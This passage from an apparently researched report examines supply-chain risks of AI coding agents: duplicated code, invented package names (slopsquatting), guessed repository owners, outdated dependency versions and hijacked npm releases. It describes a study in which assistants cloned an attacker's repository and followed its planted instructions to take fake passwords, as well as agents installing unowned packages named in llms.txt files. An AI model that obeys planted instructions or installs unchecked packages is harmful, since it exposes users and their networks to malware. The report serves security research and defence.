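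The same study also found that, across 3,858 Python pull requests, reviewers' comments on agents' work were less often angry or disgusted than their comments on people's work, so there is little sign that duplication annoyed them. But the tool that classified the comments was trained on general English, and polite comments don't prove that a reviewer missed anything.

### What GitClear's figures can show

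GitClear's reports are the usual source for the claim that AI has filled codebases with duplicated code. The first (GitClear, 2024) covered 153 million changed lines. *AI Copilot Code Quality* (GitClear, 2025) covered 211 million, from repositories owned by Google, Microsoft, Meta and other companies. GitClear published the newest edition with the toolmaker GitKraken in July 2026. According to LeadDev, it draws on 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026 and shows that duplication rose 81% and moved code fell 70%.

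Both companies gain from concern about these numbers. GitClear asks readers of its 2025 report for contact details so it can tell them about its products, and GitKraken's Insights plan includes a measure of duplicated code. This is a reason to look closely at the method, though it doesn't make the counts wrong.

GitClear sorts changed lines into types, such as copied and moved. LeadDev's October 2025 slides, *3 Ways to Sabotage Your Code with AI* (2025), show copied lines rising from 9.6% of changes in 2022 to 16.9% in 2025, while moved lines fell from 20.6% to 6.9%. GitClear treats moved lines as a sign of reuse, presumably because developers move code when they turn it into a shared function. But an agent that calls an existing function adds a line and moves nothing, so this measure misses that kind of reuse. The July edition has a better measure, the number of calls to other functions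 in new commits, which fell by 35%.

The slides' figures for AI use come from developer surveys. Duplication and AI use both rose during these years, but other changes in the industry could also explain the rise in duplication. Moved code was already falling before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It made up 25% of changes in 2021, according to GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research*, and 20.6% in 2022, according to the slides. The two figures come from different editions, so some of the drop may be due to differences in the data.

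GitClear has since measured AI use directly, with much less alarming results. *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026) used records from Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code to compare developers over 2,172 working weeks in late 2025. Regular AI users copied 4.1 times as many lines as non-users but produced 4.2 times as much work, so both groups duplicated about the same amount per unit of work.

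This doesn't rule out AI as a cause of copying. Harding points out that the regular users were often senior engineers or worked at start-ups, and he thinks the experienced ones removed duplicates before anyone else saw them. If so, the same tools could do more damage when less experienced developers use them, which he predicted would become visible by the end of 2026. Still, GitClear's only comparison of individual users doesn't support the idea that AI raises the rate of copying, and the yearly trends can't show whether it does.

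SlopCodeBench found a median rise in verbosity of only 0.002 across 321 open-source projects with enough history before and after January 2024. This doesn't rule out a large increase in copying, because SlopCodeBench measured the whole codebase at each point, while GitClear measures only the lines that change. If a project changes a small part of its code each year, copying can double in those changes and hardly affect the whole. Verbosity also includes more than duplication, and well-known open-source projects may review contributions more strictly than companies do.

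### When a duplicate does no harm

Hugging Face's transformers, one of the most widely used machine learning libraries, scores 0.451 for verbosity, slightly above the agents' average. Much of its duplication comes from giving each family of models its own file. A developer can then change one family without breaking another, but has to repeat some fixes in several files.

Code can also look alike by coincidence. If a shop's customer numbers and discount codes both have ten digits, two short functions may check them in the same way. Merging the functions would cause trouble as soon as the shop lengthened its discount codes. It helps to ask whether a fault in one copy would also be a fault in the other. It would be for the two versions of `parse_timestamp`, but might not be for the shop's two checks. Duplication also matters little in a prototype that nobody will maintain.

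Duplicated code may matter less once agents do the maintenance, since an agent can search a whole repository in seconds. SlopCodeBench offers a little support for this. The share of duplicated code hardly predicted whether an agent would pass the next stage (a correlation of −0.04) and only weakly predicted a higher cost (0.11). The program's total length predicted cost much better (0.50), and unnecessary copies add to that length.

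But these correlations cover at most eight stages of new features. Neither benchmark tested whether an agent could repair a planted fault in every copy of duplicated code. A text search would easily find exact copies, but Huang and colleagues expect agents to write mostly semantic clones, which share few words with the original. If the duplicated function checks webhook signatures, one missed copy can let forged messages in.

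## How often do agents name packages that do not exist, and what has followed?

Language models sometimes write an install command or an import line for a package that isn't in the registry, which researchers call package hallucination. This usually wastes only a step, because the install fails and the agent reads the error message and tries something else.

An invented package name becomes dangerous once someone registers it. The independent researcher Churilov (2026) notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that anyone with an email address can publish on npm or PyPI, and that neither registry reviews first-time uploads. An attacker can ask a model for code many times, collect the package names it invents, and publish malicious code under one of them. The next install of that package then succeeds and may run the attacker's code immediately.

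### How slopsquatting differs from older attacks

Registering a name that models tend to invent is called slopsquatting. In *Slopsquatting Meets Dependency Confusion* (2025), Andrew Nesbitt recalls that Seth Larson suggested the word in April 2025, while the two were discussing registries' logs of failed requests. Those logs could show which missing packages people try to install, and therefore which names would be most useful to an attacker. Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security had already described the attack in 2023.

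In typosquatting, an attacker registers a name one or two characters away from a real package's and waits for someone to mistype the real name. Slopsquatting doesn't need a typing error, because the model supplies the wrong name. The attacker can also find likely names in advance by asking the same model ordinary programming questions.

In dependency confusion, the name is correct but the package comes from the wrong place. If a company keeps a private package on its own server, an attacker can publish a package with the same name on the public registry, and a package manager that looks in both places may install the public one. Alex Birsan demonstrated this on Apple, Microsoft and dozens of other companies in 2021. A model that never invented a name could still install the wrong package this way.

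Many invented package names differ so much from real ones that a typosquatter would be unlikely to try them. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) compared 76,489 invented Python names with the closest real package name. It found that 13.4% were within two character changes of the real name, while 48.6% were six or more changes away. A filter that looks for near-copies of real names would miss most of the invented names.

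### Why models invent names and repeat them

A language model writes text in small pieces, picking each from those it calculates to be likely. It doesn't check the package registry unless the harness gives it a way to. Package names follow patterns, so a model can produce one that looks right without having seen it.

One example is the name react-codeshift, which later spread to hundreds of repositories. Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido writes in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that a model merged the names of jscodeshift and react-codemod, two real tools for rewriting old JavaScript code. He inferred this from the names, but it's a convincing explanation.

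Models may also confuse the name a program imports with the name a developer installs, as with `dateutil` and `python-dateutil`. Churilov suggests that tutorials often call a package by its module name or an informal name, and that models from different companies learn the same wrong name from them. Programs built with the JavaScript framework Ember can import `@ember/service`, but Ember ships that module only inside its main package. Models still tell people to install it separately. Nobody outside Ember can register that name, because Ember owns the `@ember/` prefix.

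Spracklen and colleagues tested other explanations. Of the invented Python names, 8.7% belonged to real JavaScript packages, so models sometimes name a package from the wrong language. Only 0.17% belonged to packages that had been on PyPI and later disappeared. All the models invented more names when asked about recent topics, presumably because their training data had little or nothing about them. The researchers did not identify the underlying cause.

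The same names come back because a model given the same prompt calculates the same probabilities. A wrong name will appear nearly every time if it is the most likely continuation, but may never appear again if it was one of many unlikely options. Spracklen and colleagues reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented package, ten times each. The same name appeared in all ten reruns for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Restricting the models to their most likely choices didn't help, which fits with the wrong name often being the most likely one.

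The 43% figure covers only four models, Python code, and prompts that had already produced an invented package name. It is not the rate at which models invent packages or the share of all invented names that are stable.

Three of the four models could also distinguish invented package names from real ones with more than 75% accuracy when the researchers asked about them directly. A model may therefore write an invented name into a program even when it could have identified the name as invented if asked.

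### What the 2024 study counted

Spracklen and colleagues first published their study in June 2024 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They tested 16 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and 13 models that anyone can download. The prompts were questions from Stack Overflow and tasks that another model had written from package descriptions. They tested 14 of the models in both Python and JavaScript and two only in Python, for a total of 30 tests. Each test used 19,200 prompts, which produced 576,000 code samples in all.

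The researchers collected package names in three ways. They searched the responses for install commands, which appeared in only 7% of the output. They also gave each code sample back to the model and asked which packages the code needed, and separately asked which packages would help with the original task. They then checked every name against lists of all PyPI and npm packages from January 10, 2024.

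This produced 2.23 million package names, of which 440,445 (19.7%) weren't on the lists. Many of these were repeats, leaving 205,474 distinct invented names. The 19.7% is a share of package names, not of programs. The University of Texas at San Antonio's own account of the research mistakenly gives 2.23 million as the number of code samples.

Most of the names came from the follow-up questions, so the study mainly measured what models output when prompted for a list of packages. The code itself may have contained fewer invented names. The average also mostly reflects the open models, whose rate was 21.7%, compared with 5.2% for the three commercial models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%.

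Models that were better at programming generally invented fewer packages. The GPT models had the lowest rates of invented packages and the highest scores on a test of code quality, and *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar relationship. These results suggested that the problem would shrink as models improved.

### Rates for newer models

Churilov repeated the experiment in April 2026 with the same prompts and five newer models, which gave 199,840 responses. The first version of his paper, published in May, reported rates of 4.62% to 6.10% and 127 names that all five models had invented. In November he checked every name again on the live registries and replaced those figures. These are the corrected ones:

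| Model | Invented share of Python package names | Invented share of JavaScript package names | Invented share of all package names | Responses with an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% | 2.15% |

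Of the models in the table, GPT-5.4-mini has the highest share of invented package names but the lowest share of responses that contain one. It returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts, and a response without code can't contain an invented package. This lowers the share of responses but doesn't affect the share of names.

The corrections show that the counts depend heavily on the counting rules. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 that Churilov removed, 189 were correct import lines for real packages that are installed under a different name, 51 were packages that already existed when the model named them but were missing from the old lists, and 44 were names that no registry would accept. The number of names that all five models invented fell from 127 to 104.

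Churilov concludes that the 2026 models name nonexistent packages about as often as the best commercial models of 2024. The comparison is rough because he took package names from install commands and import lines in the responses, while Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking the models. The newer models may also have seen the prompts in training, since the 2024 team had published them. The prompts cover libraries from 2023 and earlier, so they don't test how the newer models handle newer libraries.

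The models in this experiment couldn't use tools, so the table doesn't give the rates for coding agents. An agent can search for a package before installing it, and it notices when an install fails. *Slopsquatting*, a report by the security company TrendAI, found that coding agents that check package names invent fewer but still invent some.

Weaker models invent package names much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, including some very small ones, and found that 24.7% of the Python package names were invented. Wrongly counting standard library modules as missing packages would have raised the figure to 32.3%. One small Qwen model produced 48,330 invented names out of 100,896, so a few models that produce many names can dominate an average like this.

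### Why a lower rate can leave a usable target

An attacker needs only one made-up package name that models give to many people. The overall rate of made-up names doesn't show whether any one name is repeated that widely.

Churilov's counts for the five models add up to 6,363 mentions of 2,282 different invented names. All five models invented 104 of these names, which make up less than 5% of the names but 42% of the mentions (2,699). Each of the 104 appeared 26 times on average, or about once in every 7,700 responses. If assistants answered ten million programming questions a day with the same mix of topics, each of these names would come up about 1,300 times a day on average, or about 650 times if the rate were halved.

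Real questions differ from Churilov's prompts, and most mentions of a nonexistent package wouldn't lead to an install. But the attack costs little, since registering a package is free and Churilov estimates that his five-model experiment cost about $1,160. An attacker who registers one of the names that all five models invent can reach users of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek at once.

Outsiders can register only some of the invented names. Before publishing, Churilov sent his original list to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a security company. PyPI's rules against certain names left 41 of the Python names open to registration, and Socket found that outsiders could register 12 of the npm names, for a total of 53. All 12 npm names remain in the corrected set. PyPI's team didn't say which 41 Python names were open, so Churilov hasn't updated the Python count.

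### Names that spread by copying

A package name that a model invents once can spread if people copy it into documentation. The first well-known test of this involved huggingface-cli, a command that belongs to a package with a different name. Lanyado noticed that models repeatedly gave instructions to install huggingface-cli as if it were a separate package. He published a harmless package under that name in January 2024, and it had about 30,000 downloads in three months, according to *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* on Simon Willison's Weblog. Aikido counts Alibaba among those an attacker could have harmed by registering the name first.

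The downloads show that the name was widely used, but we can't tell from them how many people got it from a model. A developer who knew the command could have guessed the same name, and automated systems also download new packages.

On October 17, 2025, someone added 47 model-written skills to a public repository. A skill is a file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. At least two of these included instructions to run react-codeshift with `npx`, a command that runs an npm package, downloading it first if necessary. Nobody had published a package with that name. Eriksen registered it as an empty package on January 14, 2026, when 237 repositories referred to it.

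Those 237 repositories mentioned the package, but there is no evidence that they installed or ran it. Nearly all were copies of the original repository. About 100 were direct copies that kept the file in the same place, and one user put the file into more than 30 of their own repositories. So the figure mostly reflects people copying skills without checking them, not how often models invent this name.

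Eriksen counted about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal for any new npm package because mirrors and security scanners fetch it. Over the next five days there were 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3. He believes these later downloads came from agents following the skill, since downloads of unused packages normally drop to zero after the first day. That's plausible, but a download count doesn't identify who made the request. The package was empty, so it had no code to run and nobody was harmed.

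People also name packages that don't exist. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes following the official instructions for a database library and finding that the package he was supposed to run didn't exist. If someone had registered the name, he would have seen the usual install prompt and accepted it.

In August 2026 the same problem turned up in `llms.txt` files, which websites provide to give AI tools a summary of the site and links to its important pages. Jeremy Howard proposed the format in 2024, and Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers 584,107 of these files. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) reports that researchers at an Israeli start-up found 8,265 such files on 6,214 websites belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology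 companies. Of these, 120 files, each on a different site, pointed to packages or web domains that nobody had registered.

The researchers registered a few of the names and published packages that only contacted the researchers' server when run. The first contact came within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that the first came from a Fortune 500 company. Slashdot's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes Installed Unowned Code Inside Corporate Networks* (2026) identifies the agents involved as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. These contacts are stronger evidence than the react-codeshift downloads because they show that the code ran.

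Hallucination is only one possible reason for the unregistered names. TechRadar also lists human error, copying mistakes and renamed or abandoned packages. The agents were following a company's own documentation, so a model that never made up a package could do the same.

The number of files is a poor measure of the risk. Ahrefs' *We Analyzed 137K Sites* found that 97% of `llms.txt` files never get read. An attacker would do best to target the documentation of a popular developer tool, because agents have a reason to open it.

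### When agents guess who owns a repository

The best measurements of full agents come from a related mistake. Every GitHub project's address includes its owner and its name, but people usually remember only the name. A developer who tells an agent to clone a project, or download a copy of its repository, often leaves the agent to work out the owner. If the agent guesses an owner that doesn't exist, an attacker can register that account and put a project of the same name there. Spira, Cohen and colleagues call this attack HalluSquatting in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, which they published in July 2026 after informing the companies whose products they had tested.

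The researchers first asked six models without tools, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for the command to clone 15 popular projects, 100 times each. The models gave the wrong owner in 0.9% of responses for the five projects from 2013 to 2018 and in 92.4% for the ten from 2025. The researchers think the models had seen the old projects in training but not the new ones. This is also a reason to doubt that Churilov's rates would hold for new packages, although guessing an owner is harder than guessing a package name.

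Many of these wrong answers were useless to an attacker, because the owner already existed or was an obvious placeholder. But in 27% of the responses for the newer projects, the model gave an owner name that anyone could register. Often it used the project's name as the owner's name, so an attacker could predict the mistake without querying a model.

Agents cloned the correct repository far more often when they searched the web first. In 1,381 runs of Cursor's command-line agent, 93.4% of the clones were correct when the agent had searched first, and 0.9% when it hadn't. Claude Opus 4.5 searched in 73% of its runs and didn't get any owner wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in 31% and was wrong in 71.5%. The wording of the request also changed how often an agent searched. Gemini 3 Flash searched in 99% of runs when the user wrote "clone" and the project's name, but in only 2% when the user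 asked it to print the cloning command.

To test a complete attack, Spira and colleagues registered one of the invented owners and uploaded a project with harmful instructions that targeted fake passwords. They tried it on six coding assistants, with 20 attempts for each version of the attack. The assistants both downloaded the project and carried out the instructions in 20% to 65% of the attempts. Some assistants did so at once, while others did so only after an innocent follow-up question, such as how to run the project.

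A second experiment used skills from ClawHub, a marketplace for the personal assistant OpenClaw. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenClaw tried an unregistered name in 127 of 140 attempts to install a skill (91%). It often dropped the word "skill" from the name, or built a new name from the title shown on the website. But the researchers had chosen 14 skills whose names were likely to cause this problem, so the 91% isn't an estimate for skills in general.

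This evidence shows that an agent that looks things up first can make far fewer mistakes than the same model without tools, but none of it measures how often agents install invented packages from npm or PyPI. Checking only that a package exists isn't enough, because a package that an attacker has already registered will pass.

### Evidence of criminal use

Researchers controlled the names in all of these cases, and nobody is known to have been harmed. It is much harder to find a confirmed case in which a criminal registered a name because models invent it and then used it to infect someone.

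Churilov checked package registries and found that 25 of the 2,282 names his models had invented in April, about 1%, had been registered by early November. Two of these packages were empty, npm had removed one as malicious, and he didn't inspect the contents of the other 22. Researchers and companies also register names to prevent attackers from using them, so a registration alone doesn't show bad intent.

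An accident allowed Churilov to test whether publishing invented names leads attackers to register them. On April 30, a day after sending his list to PyPI and Socket in confidence, he uploaded it to a public repository, where it stayed public for six months. During that time, people registered one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% of each group. With so few published names, the test could have detected only a large effect, but people clearly did not rush to register them.

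At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the experiment, until the registries removed it. This is consistent with slopsquatting, but the attackers may have chosen those names for other reasons. More than half of the 104 shared names are one character away from a real package, so an ordinary typosquatter could have picked the same ones. The models may also have learned some of the names from lists of malicious packages.

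The label "malicious" also covers packages published by security researchers, not just criminals. Churilov relied on OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages. According to OpenSourceMalware, 25% to 41% of the malicious packages added to OSV between October 2024 and January 2025 came from researchers looking for bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of security flaws. The package that npm removed could have been one of these.

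OpenSourceMalware describes a package still on npm, with 168,000 downloads, as an invented name that someone has put to malicious use. *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク* (三村, 2026) reports that the `llms.txt` researchers found a real malicious npm package connected with the login service Clerk, though it gives the number of files as 8,565 and the English reports give 8,265. Neither report establishes that the attacker got the name from a model, and the 168,000 downloads could include downloads by people who typed the name themselves and by scanners that fetch every package.

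## What are the risks of packages that do exist?

Looking up a name before installing it protects an agent from packages that don't exist, but real packages pose four separate risks to a project. On the day of installation, a check against public security advisories would usually reveal only one of them.

| Risk | What goes wrong | What an advisory check shows that day |
|---|---|---|
| Known-vulnerable version | The agent picks a release whose flaw is already public | The flaw, and usually a fixed version |
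| Hijacked release | An attacker publishes a bad version of a trusted package | Usually nothing for the first few hours |
| Abandonment | Nobody repairs the package any more | Nothing until someone reports a flaw |
| Package built to attract models | An attacker writes a useful-looking package and documents it so that models will recommend it | Nothing until someone exposes it |

No single choice of version protects against all four risks. The newest release normally has the fewest known flaws, but hijackers also publish their code as the newest release.

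### How often agents choose versions with known flaws

Singla, Amusuo and colleagues (2026) provide the best figures from real projects in *Understanding Security Risks of AI Agents' Dependency Updates*, an earlier version of their benchmark paper. They examined 117,062 dependency changes, 53,277 by agents in the AIDev dataset and the rest by people working on the same repositories. For every package a pull request added or updated, they checked the chosen version against the advisories that were already public.

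| Measure | Agents | People | Calculated as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-vulnerable choices | 2.46% (924 of 37,574) | 1.64% (659 of 40,110) | Share of additions and updates |
| Patched version available | 86.6% | 83.3% | Share of the vulnerable choices |
| Major upgrade needed | 36.8% (340) | 12.9% (85) | Share of the vulnerable choices |
| Vulnerable dependencies fixed | 826 | 1,975 | Removals and updates that got rid of a flawed version |
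| Net effect | −98 | +1,316 | Fixed minus newly introduced |

The researchers estimated how hard each flaw would be to fix by looking for the smallest upgrade to a release without it. A major upgrade may break the code that calls the package. *Update from Hell* (2026) had agents upgrade a dependency and repair whatever broke, and found this difficult even for the strongest combinations of model and harness.

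In 0.90% of all additions and updates, agents chose a version so outdated that fixing its flaw required a major upgrade. That was about four times the 0.21% rate for people, a much wider relative gap than the one between 2.46% and 1.64%. Agents chose flawed versions with no available fix only slightly more often than people did, in 0.33% of cases compared with 0.27%.

Some of these choices may have done no harm. A manifest entry can give a range of versions that starts at a flawed one, and the package manager may then install a repaired one. The study also didn't measure whether programs ever ran the flawed code. The flaws in the versions agents chose were less severe on average, too: 12.0% were critical, compared with 23.3% in the versions people chose.

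### Why the tasks limit the comparison

The agents and the people weren't assigned the same tasks, which matters most when comparing their net effects. Of the 1,414 gap between the agents' −98 and the people's +1,316, 1,149 comes from people fixing more flawed dependencies and only 265 from agents introducing more. Whether a pull request fixes old dependencies depends largely on the task. Removing a flawed dependency also counts as fixing it, so a developer who deletes an old sample application gets credit for every flawed package it listed. The human pull requests did include larger deletions, with a quarter of them removing at least 232 lines, while a quarter of the agents' pull requests removed at least 65.

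Comparing 2.46% with 1.64% is fairer, because these rates cover only cases where somebody chose a version. But an agent that adds a package to an old project may have to pick an old version to match. One pull request based on an outdated template can also add dozens of flawed versions, so the 924 choices aren't 924 independent mistakes. For this reason, Singla and colleagues use the human figures only as context.

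The figures are also based on agents from early and mid-2025. Copilot and Devin made 63% of the agents' dependency changes, and Claude Code made only 2.7%.

### Version numbers from memory

Models likely choose outdated versions partly because they write version numbers from memory. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 Python tasks from Stack Overflow and asked them to state the version of each library they used. Depending on the model, 36.7% to 55.7% of the tasks with stated versions included at least one version with a known flaw. In one example, a model specified version 41.0.3 of the `cryptography` library, which has seven known flaws but installs without warning.

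The models mostly named the same few popular releases, which came out 9 to 31 months before each model's training data ended. In 72% to 91% of cases, the flaw was public before the training data ended. Newer training data alone may therefore not solve the problem, presumably because a version that was popular for years appears in far more text than the release that fixed it.

These rates are much higher than 2.46% partly because they are percentages of tasks rather than packages, and a task counts if it has even one bad version. The models also had no access to a registry.

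Coding agents can declare outdated versions of real packages. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave two agents 60 tasks that each called for a popular package without naming it. They counted a version as stale if the agent's dependency entry ruled out the latest release. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 declared a stale version in 42 of 146 runs (29%), and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 54 of 139 (39%).

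The agents tended to declare stale versions when they had to write the version number themselves. Neither declared any on npm or PyPI, because they generally used install commands that fetch the latest release. Both declared stale versions in all 30 runs with GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for a repository. It has no install command, so the agent types the version itself, such as `actions/checkout@v4` when the latest release was 7.0.1. On Maven, the main Java registry, the agents also write the version into a file by hand. Opus looked up versions first in 24 of 30 runs and declared stale ones in 6, while DeepSeek looked them up in 14 and declared stale ones in 19.

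A stale version isn't necessarily vulnerable, and some old versions were deliberate choices to stay compatible with other software. The npm result is based on only nine Opus runs, because the agent didn't use the package in most npm tasks. Still, an agent that lets the package manager choose the version seems to avoid most of this risk in a new project.

### Where the "one in five" claim comes from

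In November 2026, the security company CleanStart reported that only 20% of AI-generated dependency recommendations were both valid and free of known flaws (Mitchell, 2026, *Study warns AI software recommendations hide growing risk*). CleanStart compiled its report from published sources and did not measure this itself. The figure matches one that Endor Labs, which sells application security tools, published a year earlier.

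Endor Labs' *State of Dependency Management 2025* (Plate and Compagna, 2025) reports that 49% of the dependency versions that coding agents imported had known vulnerabilities and 34% didn't exist. The remaining 17% existed and had no known vulnerabilities. The test used the coding tool Cursor with three models, with and without extra tools, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber (2025).

Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *80% of AI-Suggested Dependencies Contain Risks* puts the share of suggested dependencies that are vulnerable at 44% to 49%, depending on the model. Resilient Cyber puts the share that don't exist at 15.5% to 33.7%. The safe share rose from about 20% to 57% when the agents had security tools, so the 80% in the title applies to agents without them.

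When an agent asks for a version that doesn't exist, the install fails and the agent has to try again. An attacker can't exploit a made-up version number as easily as a made-up package name, because only someone with access to the package can publish a new version of it.

Models very likely did make these mistakes in 2025. SD Times reports that in a separate test by Sonatype, another security company, 27.75% of about 37,000 recommended upgrades pointed to versions that didn't exist. The recommendations came from GPT-5 between June and August 2025, according to Digital Today. But "only 20% are safe" describes what models recommended from memory in 2025 when nothing corrected them, so it is a poor description of an agent that installs packages with npm or pip in late 2026.

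### Hijacked releases of trusted packages

In a hijacking, an attacker gains the ability to publish under a trusted package's name and releases a new version with harmful code. In late August 2025, attackers stole a publishing token from the Nx project and used it to release several malicious packages that collected users' data. These packages were available for about four hours, according to Sonatype's *Ongoing npm Software Supply Chain Attack Exposes New Risks*.

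In early September, a phishing attack gave criminals access to another maintainer's npm account. The account belonged to Josh Junon, and the attack affected 18 packages, according to SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks*. Decipher's *GitHub aims to improve npm security after malware campaigns* (2025) reports that the maintainers noticed within hours. A week later, a worm called Shai-Hulud stole login details from developers' machines and used them to infect other packages those developers could publish. It reached 195 packages.

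A machine that installs a fresh copy of one package once a month, at a random time, has about a 0.6% chance of hitting a four-hour window (4 of 720 hours). A build server that installs the same packages many times a day is much more likely to hit it, and a worm needs only one machine with the right login details. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* found that half of organisations use some third-party libraries within a day of their release.

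A lockfile protects a project that already has the package, but it doesn't help when an agent adds a new one, since the install command fetches the latest release unless a version is specified. Installing the latest release helps agents avoid stale versions but exposes them to recently hijacked packages, which is the argument for waiting periods before installing new releases.

Bloom Security, which sells protection for company computers, estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical machine and close to 350 on a developer's (Adebayo, 2026, *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*). The figures come from Bloom's own customers and don't show how many of the packages people would have installed anyway.

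### When the publishing system itself fails

GitHub, which owns npm, responded to the 2025 attacks by shortening token lifetimes and encouraging trusted publishing, which had become generally available that July. With trusted publishing, the maintainer tells npm which repository and which workflow file (a script for an automated job) may publish the package. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token, which npm exchanges for a publishing credential. The credential expires within minutes, so there is no long-lived secret for an attacker to steal.

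Attackers then targeted the workflows. In May 2026, a group called TeamPCP published packages through the build workflow of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, without stealing a password. Phoenix Security's *Mini Shai-Hulud* reports about 170 affected packages, including some from other projects.

On June 1, 2026, more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages carried a worm that steals login details. Proulx's BoostSecurity article, *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, explains that the attackers took over a maintainer's account and put a fake release workflow on temporary branches (side copies of the code) without touching the protected main branch. The article points out that npm checked the workflow's filename but accepted it from any branch.

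Bloom found another weakness, which it called SlugFest. npm identified a trusted repository by its owner and name, not by the permanent number GitHub gives each repository. If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, an attacker could register the old name, add a workflow with the right filename and publish the package. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) describes how Bloom carried out the whole attack on its own package.

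The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that the attack worked only if the maintainer had set up trusted publishing but never used that repository to publish, because the first successful publication ties the package to the permanent number. Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. That averages several hundred per package, so few of them were popular.

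Bloom reported the flaw on June 6, and GitHub announced a fix on October 2. A new configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer publishes with it. Nobody knows whether criminals used the flaw before the fix. Bloom says it blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages, though that package may not have been infected.

### PromptMink and packages written for models

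An attacker who can't hijack a popular package can try to make a new one look like the best choice. *幽靈依賴* (張, 2026) describes how the North Korean group Famous Chollima does this in a campaign called PromptMink. The attackers publish a decoy package that does something useful, and they write convincing documentation so that language models will recommend it. The decoy depends on a second package, which contains the malware.

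An agent that reads the decoy's source code would find nothing wrong, because the harmful code is in a transitive dependency. Checking that the package exists or doing a trial run wouldn't reveal the problem either, since the decoy works. Researchers also found Reddit posts praising the fake packages, apparently written by bots. These posts could influence models that find them in a web search or later train on them.

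The campaign began in September 2025 with cryptocurrency packages for Solana developers. In February 2026 the attackers switched to a single program that included its own copy of Node.js. In March they switched to a smaller component written in Rust, which was harder to detect.

All this shows what the attackers wanted models to do, but not how often a model recommended one of the packages or how many victims resulted from an agent's choice. Good documentation would also attract people searching for packages. North Korean groups attack established packages too. Amazon holds one of these groups responsible for a surge in attacks on open-source software, according to *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026).

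### What "maintained" can mean

An agent told to prefer maintained packages needs signals it can check. Most of the available signals are weak evidence of safety, and an attacker can fake some of them.

An agent can easily look up when a package last had a release and how regularly releases appear. If releases have stopped, the maintainer may have left, or the package may simply be finished. A function that pads text to a given length, for example, can go years without needing a change. Frequent releases are also weak evidence that a package is safe. In a fake recruitment campaign, Lazarus, another North Korean group, first published clean versions of its packages to build trust and then gradually added harmful code. One of the packages, bigmathutils, had more than 10,000 downloads before anyone flagged it, 張 reports.

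The time between the report of a flaw and the release that fixes it is a better guide to whether anybody will repair a package than the advisories themselves. But a package may have no advisories because nobody has examined it. Arghire's *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (2026) reports that the attackers behind a campaign called MALFEX have published eight malicious npm packages since August 2023, with 40,000 downloads in total. Advisories didn't cover all of them, according to eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026).

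Existing advisories may be incomplete. Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) found that the US government's vulnerability database had given no severity score to 65% of the open-source flaws it recorded. An agent that filters for "high" or "critical" flaws would miss all of them.

The number of maintainers is a rough guide to whether a package would still be maintained if one person left. In a review of 47 leading projects outside npm, a few developers wrote most of the changes in 40% of them, so requiring many active maintainers would exclude a lot of good software. More maintainers also means more accounts to attack, and the Red Hat hijackers needed just one. The attacker behind the 2024 XZ Utils backdoor contributed useful patches for months and became a co-maintainer more than a year before adding the harmful code, so the project would have looked safer by its maintainer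 count.

Signed releases give the strongest technical guarantee, but people often misunderstand it. npm can attach provenance to a package, which is a signed record of where and how it was built. This record does not show that the person who started the build was authorized to do so. The infected Red Hat packages had valid provenance, as did a compromised package in the GHAPPIER campaign, which *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in September.

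The provenance record is still useful if someone reads it. For the Red Hat packages, it correctly listed the temporary branches, and for a package published through SlugFest, it would have listed the attacker's repository. Checking only that the signature is valid would not have caught either case, but an agent could also compare the repository and branch with those of earlier releases and stop if they had changed.

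### Do more discovered flaws make packages riskier?

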